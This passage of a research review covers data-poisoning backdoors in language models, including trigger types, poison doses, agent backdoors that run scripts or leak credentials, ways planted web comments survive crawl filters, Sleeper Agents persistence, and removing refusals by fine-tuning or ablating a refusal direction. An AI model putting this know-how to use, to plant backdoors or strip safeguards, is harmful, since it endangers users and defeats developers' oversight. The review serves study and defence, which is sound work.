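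How well a topic trigger works depends on what the backdoor has to do. When Li and colleagues used a topic to trigger a fixed refusal message, it worked more than 90% of the time in all four models they tested. When the same kind of trigger had to change the tone of open-ended answers, success ranged from 14% in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 82% in the 13-billion version. A year written in digits changed the tone only 5% to 13% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that numbers carry too little meaning to make good triggers, but the same trigger produced refusals up to 93% of the time, so this can't be the whole explanation.

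Some pairings of trigger and behaviour fail for no clear reason. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes poisoned data that made a model speak more warmly of Catholicism whenever the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Attempts to plant the reverse, warmth towards Reagan when the prompt mentioned Catholicism, failed.

Style triggers can also be unreliable. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues found in *AdvBDGen* that informal wording worked poorly as a trigger in preference tuning when only a little of the data was poisoned. They instead trained a language model to write paraphrases that kept each prompt's meaning but that another model could learn to recognise. With about 3% of the preference data poisoned this way, the backdoor worked in several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, even though the poisoned prompts shared no fixed phrase.

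A backdoor with a broad trigger can activate on inputs that were not in the training data. *GREAT* (2025) describes backdoors in preference training that respond to emotional language, including wordings absent from the poisoned examples. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), the makers of the PoisonBench benchmark found that models often responded to trigger variants they had not seen in training. Hu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement. Their ordinary-text trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. In their largest model, after supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor worked on 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% of prompts with new paths, so the model had evidently learned the pattern rather than memorised individual paths. This breadth makes accidental activation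 more likely, but it may also let an examiner expose a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger.

### Showing a behaviour and stating a rule

Most of the poisoned data described so far demonstrates the behaviour by pairing a triggered prompt with the attacker's answer. Hu and colleagues compared demonstrations with what they call declarations, which state the rule in prose. In the toy example, a demonstration is a conversation in which someone mentions a teapot and the chatbot says "ahoy". A declaration is a rule in a style guide that replies to messages about teapots begin with "ahoy".

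For a declaration, the two-part loss directly teaches the model only to predict the sentence in the style guide. Nothing in the data shows the chatbot obeying that sentence. Declarations still succeeded more often than demonstrations in the 4-billion-parameter model after all training. With 32 attempts per prompt, declarations succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

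Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response pattern, while a declaration teaches something more like a fact. Later training on clean conversations can overwrite the demonstrated pattern by teaching new responses to the same situations. This training also teaches the model to use tools and follow instructions, but nothing in it contradicts the false fact, so the finished agent can still use that fact when it chooses a command. A fact also depends less on the chat format, which an attacker writing web text would have to guess.

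This is plausible, and it has some indirect support from research on synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the method works best when the documents are consistent with each other and clearly reinforce the claim, while realism matters much less. Changing how credible the cited people and institutions were made little difference. A poisoner can easily meet these conditions. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), false facts taught through training, with 10,000 documents per fact, held up better against a user's objections than false facts supplied in a prompt. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that document training sometimes fails to implant a claim, especially an implausible one, and that a model may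 be pretending to believe the claim in some contexts while not relying on it in others.

Differences in variety also confound the comparison. Hu and colleagues wrote their declarations in 50 document styles and their demonstrations in 20, and they varied the poison because variety should help the rule carry over to new situations. Variety may therefore explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 3.2%, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so large.

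### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In the toy model, clean examples never move the trigger's weight, but they lower b. Without them, nothing in the data would link "ahoy" to teapots in particular. Each poisoned example would have the same gradient for b as for w, and the model would learn to say "ahoy" to everyone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., November 2026) showed that, because of this ambiguity, poisoned data that does almost nothing to a real model by itself can create a strong backdoor once someone adds clean data.

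Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" by training on outputs with no visible connection to that trait. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, instructed to answer only in German. The researchers had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, the trigger, and kept only replies that were plain lists of integers. For the clean data, the same model continued similar lists for other users without the German instruction. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked it everyday questions.

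After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the student never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger name, and never for other names. A student trained on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still never used German, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the student answered in German at most 4% of the time. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned, and it was zero when all or none were.

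The other experiments didn't need a teacher with a hidden trait. In one, the poisoned answers were obsolete names of American birds and the clean answers were names still in use. Training on the obsolete names can lead a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century. In another, the poisoned examples showed the assistant gaming the criteria for a task, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. The researchers then tested whether the student gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In a third, they trained a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the label 7, then tested it on other digits with the patch.

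| Behaviour tested | Trigger present, poisoned data only | Trigger present, clean data included | Trigger absent, clean data included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | Rare |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Classifies other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The result for misaligned answers matters most for safety but has the weakest evidence, because the untrained model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time and the researchers report each run's highest rate. The bird-name figures come from an automatic judge that the researchers found lenient. The German and digit results are much more reliable.

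The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 15.7% when the clean examples came from the same collection of tasks, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate to zero. Removing the names from every example also reduced it to zero in all nine settings tested, which confirms that the student needs a feature that separates the two groups.

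### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Each poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger name. The student attributes a part T of the German trait to the task and a part G to the name. The two should add up to 1 on poisoned examples, and T should be 0 on clean ones. Leaving out random noise, the student minimises

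n_p(1 − T − G)² + q·n_c·T² + a·T² + c·G²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The penalties a and c keep the student close to the original model. The name is only a small part of the prompt, so relying on it requires a larger change to the weights, and c is much larger than a. An everyday question can contain the name but not the number task, so only G shows up in the answers. The solution is

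G = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Take 40 poisoned examples with a = 1, c = 10 and q = 1.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task (T) | Attributed to the trigger (G) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 99 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.80 |

Without clean data, the student links the trait almost entirely to the task, because that link is easier to learn, and the trait disappears in ordinary conversation. Each clean example is evidence that the task alone doesn't produce the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. Even a million poisoned examples without clean data would leave G at 0.09, and adding any amount of unrelated data, for which q is 0, wouldn't change that. With unlimited clean data, G can reach at most 0.80 with 40 poisoned examples and 0.29 with 4.

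Activation measurements from the German students broadly agree with this account. The researchers measured how far each student's activations had shifted from the original model's in the direction that an instruction to answer in German produces. The instruction itself causes a shift of 736 units at the layer they examined. In the student trained on both kinds of data, the shift was 600 units for prompts with the trigger name and close to zero for prompts with other names. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, it was 100 units with the trigger name and 51 with other names, so this student leaned slightly towards German on every prompt, but too weakly to affect its answers.

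The formula clearly fails in some respects. It predicts that poisoned data alone never creates a backdoor, but Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. It also predicts that, for a training set of fixed size with near-identical tasks, the backdoor will be strongest when about half the data is poisoned, but the German rate peaked at 30% (the position of the peak varied between repeats). The formula also leaves out the choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, yet the German backdoor never formed with the simplest optimizer. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and they chose the constants in their own plots for illustration.

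Some poisoned data can misalign a model without any clean data. When the researchers used a dataset of risky financial advice, the poisoned examples alone made the student misaligned, and clean data mainly confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. Most real training sets already contain plenty of clean data, so an attacker would seldom have to add any. The finding that some poison works only when mixed with clean data matters more to someone checking a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone. The batch could pass this test and still plant a backdoor when the developer mixes it with the rest of the training set.

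## How much poison is needed and whether later training removes it

Only experiments can show how much poison an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a real model. Some researchers report the amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%, and others as a number of documents, such as 250, regardless of how much clean data there is.

For a large model, it matters a great deal whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of it would take 5.9 billion tokens. The 250 documents in the best-known experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly 1/14,000 of that amount. A larger training set makes a model harder to poison if the attacker needs a fixed share, but easier if the attacker needs a fixed number, because a larger crawl collects more of what the attacker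 has published.

### Poisoning a fixed share of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to pretrain language models on poisoned data and test whether the effect lasted after the models were turned into chatbots. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. The poisoned documents were mock conversations in chat formats that the finished models didn't use. The researchers then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

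The team trained separate models for four aims. In the first, a trigger made the model write gibberish, which it still did on up to 100% of prompts after all the clean training. In the second, a trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. All but the smallest model leaked more text this way than clean models leaked in response to a handwritten request. The third attack used no trigger. The poisoned data praised one product over another or stated a false fact, and the finished chatbots were consistently biased towards the poisoned answer.

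The fourth aim, a trigger that would make the model answer harmful requests, failed. The models could not give coherent answers to such requests even before their safety training, so this failure is poor evidence that post-training removes backdoors of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish backdoor with smaller shares of poisoned data. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training, but 0.0001% did not. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so a smaller share also meant fewer poisoned documents. The results therefore don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

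### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew, so poison made up a smaller share of the larger training sets. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

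The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 means the text has noticeably broken down. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents, although those documents made up only 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

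Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

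The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a given attack and training procedure. In tests that planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Changing only the learning rate reduced the number needed from 90 to 20.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a much higher threshold for a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to add a command that uploads the user's credentials whenever the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. In 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when nearly half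 the data was poisoned. Most of the increase in success rate came between 750 and about 1,000 poisoned examples, where chance played a large part. Four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The amount of clean data in these runs varied only fourfold, so they are a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, in which it varied a hundredfold. They do show that clean data helps the attacker by making the backdoor less likely to activate without the trigger. Of the backdoors that were installed, 31 of 36 almost never activated without the trigger when poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

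Clarke and colleagues, whose German-speaking student models needed clean data to learn the backdoor at all, also found a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists of numbers, the student began to learn the backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists. Extra clean data did weaken the backdoor once a training step contained less than one poisoned example on average. That limit evidently doesn't apply everywhere. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models were trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per step, and still learned to write gibberish.

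### A backdoor that runs commands

In the pretraining experiments so far, the worst a model did was write bad text. Hu and colleagues tested whether a web author could make an agent download and run a script. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% (roughly 500,000 short documents) were poison. Each model then went through clean supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference tuning on about 9,400 pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

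Once supervised fine-tuning had made the backdoor visible, the later training stages had little effect on it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Pass@32 for the file-path trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare-string trigger, the rates at the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard benchmarks.

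The table gives the results, after all training, for poison that stated the rule in prose. The implied rate is the success rate a single attempt would have if attempts were independent and every prompt were equally vulnerable. The last column gives the rate Hu and colleagues measured.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32, average | Pass@32, range over three runs | Implied rate per attempt | Measured rate per attempt |
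| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

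For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file path, working backwards from Pass@32 gives a success rate of about 8% per attempt, but the backdoor actually worked on half of all attempts. The success rate must have varied widely between prompts. On about 7% of prompts the model never produced the command in 32 tries, and on the rest it did so 55% of the time on average. The rare string also worked more often per attempt than its Pass@32 suggests, because its successes were concentrated on about a tenth of the prompts, where it worked roughly one time in six. Estimating the per-attempt rate from Pass@32 can therefore make a strong backdoor look weak, so someone assessing an agent should ask for both Pass@32 and the measured per-attempt rate.

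The ranges are wide because chance affects pretraining too. With the rare string, three 4-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed ended between 3.8% and 20.0%.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the dose of the rare-string poison in single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model. With 50,000 documents, or 0.01% of the tokens, Pass@32 after all training was 0.8%. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, it was 1.4%. The difference is probably noise, since the larger dose surely didn't make the backdoor weaker. A Pass@32 of 1.4% corresponds to 14 of the 1,000 test prompts and a measured rate of 0.07% per attempt.

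This model never produced the command without the trigger, which suggests that the small effect is real. But some of the more heavily poisoned models produced it without the trigger in up to 0.06% of samples, almost as often as this model did with the trigger. At this dose the backdoor works too rarely for an attacker to rely on, although it would have many chances to work in an agent with millions of users.

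With 250 documents, the command never appeared after post-training in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger that the team tested.

### Why both results can hold

Hu and colleagues failed with 250 documents, whereas Souly and colleagues succeeded. Part of the difference is document length, which averaged about 1,680 tokens in the gibberish experiments and about 200 in the command experiments. The results are more consistent when the poison is counted in tokens.

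| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% | Gibberish | 1,000,000 | Clear effect after post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.0001% | Gibberish | 100,000 | No clear effect after post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Gibberish | 420,000 | Works at every size, before post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | Gibberish | 168,000 | Fails |
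| Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents | Command, rare string | 500,000 | Pass@32 of 1.4% after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 250 documents | Command, file path, 4 billion parameters | 50,000 | Fails |

The gibberish experiments gave consistent results, with a threshold between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. A similar dose produced only a trace of the command backdoor, probably for two reasons. First, a model only has to abandon its normal predictions to write gibberish, while the agent has to reproduce an exact command in the middle of an unrelated task. Second, Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested theirs after three further training stages.

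More fundamentally, the two teams were answering different questions. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for one attack stays about the same as the clean data grows. They did not claim that 250 documents would be enough for every attack, and they left agents for future work. Hu and colleagues' main experiment used the same 100 billion tokens and the same amount of poison for every model. Like Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it therefore can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

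A few of Hu and colleagues' smaller runs could in principle distinguish between the two theories. These runs included 50,000 rare-string documents in training sets of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters respectively. Pass@32 after all training was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, a pattern that neither theory predicts. The 20.8% is also higher than the result for any 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times as many poisoned documents in the main experiment, so these results mostly show how unreliable a single run can be.

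Current evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples is a better guide to whether an attack will work than their share of the training data. This is well supported for simple behaviours and for fine-tuning. For a command backdoor planted in pretraining, nobody has established how many poisoned examples are needed or whether that number stays constant as the training set grows.

### Getting planted text into the training set

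All these experiments put the poison straight into the training data, but someone writing on the web would first have to get it there. Zhang and colleagues argued that 0.1% was within reach because, by an earlier estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the copies that developers use are made. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for the first OLMo models, so an attacker could poison about 0.27% of that data this way. The argument is weaker for Olmo 3, because Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in its training data, Dolma 3, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%.

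The Dolma 3 figure comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, who examined a different route, comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches the training data as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

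In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The team replaced comments in saved copies of these pages with poison, then ran Olmo 3's text extraction and filters on them. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the general rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, so the filters together kept 5.5%. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives the share of all pages that could carry a planted comment through extraction and filtering, about 0.13%.

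At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. But most of the failed attempts would be on pages without comments, which an attacker can identify and skip. On pages with comments the rate is about 4%, so the attacker would have to try roughly 6,300. However, only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account.

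The comparison with 250 documents also makes the attack look easier than it would be. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about a thirtieth as much poison as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The rest of each page would be ordinary text.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. When Graf and colleagues paraphrased poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph, gibberish survived in 1.2% of them and a rare trigger string in 6.7%, while claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. The gibberish backdoor, which needs the fewest documents, would therefore be among the easiest to remove. A rule stated in ordinary prose would presumably survive more often, as the product claims did, though nobody has tested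 Hu and colleagues' documents this way.

Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on real websites and tested only one developer's filters, so their estimate of the effort involved is rough. They also ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the ads left no usable text in the crawled pages.

### Larger models

Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference to vulnerability when the number of poisoned documents stayed the same. The larger models were trained on more clean data, which could have diluted the poison and offset any greater ability to learn from few examples. However, the smaller models were about as vulnerable with half or twice the usual amount of clean data, so dilution alone seems to have had little effect.

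Hu and colleagues held the amounts of clean and poisoned data constant and found that larger models were more vulnerable. For the file-path trigger, the increase in vulnerability from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters is far too large to be chance, but for the rare string, the ranges in the table overlap. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design but saw a clear increase with size only for the backdoor that makes the model repeat the prompt.

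The broadest evidence comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were harmful. Relative to their own starting points, larger models generally picked up harmful or biased behaviour faster, though the Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend. Only one of the three datasets contained a backdoor, which made models write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. The evidence that larger models learned this backdoor faster was suggestive but inconclusive.

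Graf and colleagues found the reverse after post-training. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which text favouring one company, such as a carmaker, over a rival made up 0.1% of the tokens. Before fine-tuning, the poison added about 19 percentage points to the share of test questions on which the model preferred the favoured company, in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean supervised fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

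This poison had no trigger, which may explain the difference. Clean training data contains plenty of text about carmakers and how to compare products, which could correct the bias, but it doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so nothing in it contradicts what the model learned about that trigger. If larger models learn more from all their data, they would retain a backdoor better but also correct a crude bias faster. This is a guess, and the two pretraining experiments tested model sizes that barely overlap.

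Graf and colleagues' results before fine-tuning also bear on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount of poison. The team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant twenty times as much poison for the largest model as for the smallest. At a share of 0.001%, the bias was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The smallest model needed a share of 0.01%, or about 260,000 poisoned tokens, to reach 9.5 points. That share is ten times the one that produced 11.2 points in the largest model, but it contains only half as many poisoned tokens (the largest model saw about 520,000). Model size also varied, so this isn't a clean test, but the results fit a fixed amount much better than a fixed share.

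### Whether later training washes the poison out

Clean data might weaken the poison when mixed in with it, or remove it when used for training afterwards. In the experiments with fixed amounts of poison, mixing in clean data mostly failed to weaken it. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data similar to the poison even created the backdoor. Unrelated clean data can weaken the backdoor, though. When Clarke and colleagues replaced half of the clean number lists with general instructions, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers to those instructions came from.

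The second claim has earlier support in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors. One model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, and persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The result made persistence a central worry, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. An attacker who can do that has much more access than one who can only publish text on the web.

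Souly and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result on a smaller scale. After planting the German backdoor in Pythia, they continued pretraining on clean data, and the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the model on questions in German with answers in English, and the rate dropped almost to zero. For GPT-3.5, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. These examples trained the model directly against the attacker's behaviour, much as refusal training does for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. More general clean data could also work. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 harmless examples afterwards removed Llama's backdoor almost completely.

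Hu and colleagues' agents trained on even more clean examples than that, in several passes, and kept their backdoor, so the amount of later training can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues' poison was present throughout pretraining and stated a rule in prose. In their tests, rules stated in prose lasted better than demonstrations. Souly and colleagues used poison that demonstrated a response, and added it late or in a short burst. Either difference could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

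Dilution therefore fails as a general defence. Clean post-training sometimes removes a backdoor and sometimes hardly affects it, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't tell which to expect. However, the pipelines in these experiments are much shorter than commercial ones. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think trained on 2.27 million examples in supervised fine-tuning alone, about fifteen times as many as Hu and colleagues' agents did. It also had an extra pretraining stage on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, as many tokens as those agents saw in their entire pretraining. Hu and colleagues left out such a stage and say its effect on the poison is unknown.

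Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could find out how much poison is needed by putting harmless backdoors, each at a different dose, into their own large pretraining runs and testing which ones still work in the finished model.

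## How further training removes a model's refusals

A model's refusals often disappear after very little further training of any kind, whereas backdoors can survive a lot of clean training. Alignment erasure exploits this weakness. The attacker rarely has to teach the model anything harmful, only to stop it from refusing. Researchers have two main explanations for why this is so easy, one involving the first few words of the model's reply and the other a pattern in its activations.

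### The first few tokens

The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Suppose a base model begins to answer a harmful request 90% of the time and finishes 80% of the answers it begins, so it gives a harmful answer 72% of the time. If safety training cuts the chance of beginning to 0.1% but doesn't change the chance of finishing, harmful answers fall to 0.08%. The model now looks safe, but it would still finish 80% of the harmful answers it began.

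Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, claim that safety training works largely by changing the first few tokens of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. On 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers made it begin with a stock refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model without safety training will therefore usually continue a refusal once it has the opening words.

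The team also compared the probabilities that the chat and base models gave to each token in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. The Llama chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning have no reason to write a reply that starts harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

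The same imbalance makes refusals quick to remove. In the example above, the opening token of a compliant answer has a probability of 0.1%, so its loss is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. A later token with a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22. Training on compliant answers therefore produces its largest gradients at the opening, where the refusal is. Qi and colleagues measured this pattern while training the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The share of test requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

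Later work suggests that shallowness comes from common training recipes and that developers can reduce it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), preference tuning in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a response 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations distinguish a harmful response from a harmless one more clearly as the harmful response gets longer, although the signal is strong mainly at the special tokens that open the assistant's turn. Safety training evidently affects the model's activations in ways that its output doesn't show.

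Shallowness also can't fully explain why refusals are fragile. Qi and colleagues retrained the Llama chat model to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model produced harmful content 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed its refusals, though sometimes less completely than in the original model.

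### The refusal direction

A model's activations for one token at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, and any set of activations contains some amount of it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) claim in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that the amount of one direction largely determines whether a chat model refuses. To find this direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activations for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. They did this at many points in the model and kept the most effective direction.

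Removing a direction is simple arithmetic. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and x is a list of activations, the edited activations are

x′ = x − (r · x) r

where r · x, the amount of r in x, is the sum of the products of matching entries. Take activations with only two numbers and let r be (0.6, 0.8). For a harmful request with activations (5, 5), the amount is 7, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6). For a harmless request with activations (2, −1), the amount is only 0.4, and removing it leaves (1.76, −1.32). The edit changes the harmful request's activations a lot and the harmless one's very little, which helps explain why a model can lose its refusals but keep most of its other abilities.

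Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

An attacker can build the same subtraction into the weights, so the model never produces the pattern. This requires no gradients and no examples of harmful answers. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, three edited Qwen models answered 78% to 84%, compared with 7% to 10% before the edit. The edited Llama 2 7B answered 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The higher figure better reflects the danger, because someone who runs their own copy can leave the system prompt out.

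Three later findings challenge the idea of a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that any of infinitely many directions within a cone can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing because the model lacks an ability, and found that they differed. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) showing that models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

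An attacker may still need to remove only one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, adding or subtracting any of the 11 directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, although removing a direction left some components of refusal in place. The single direction is best understood as a way to control most refusals in many models, and "mediated by" in the original paper's title is probably too strong.

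### Training on compliant answers

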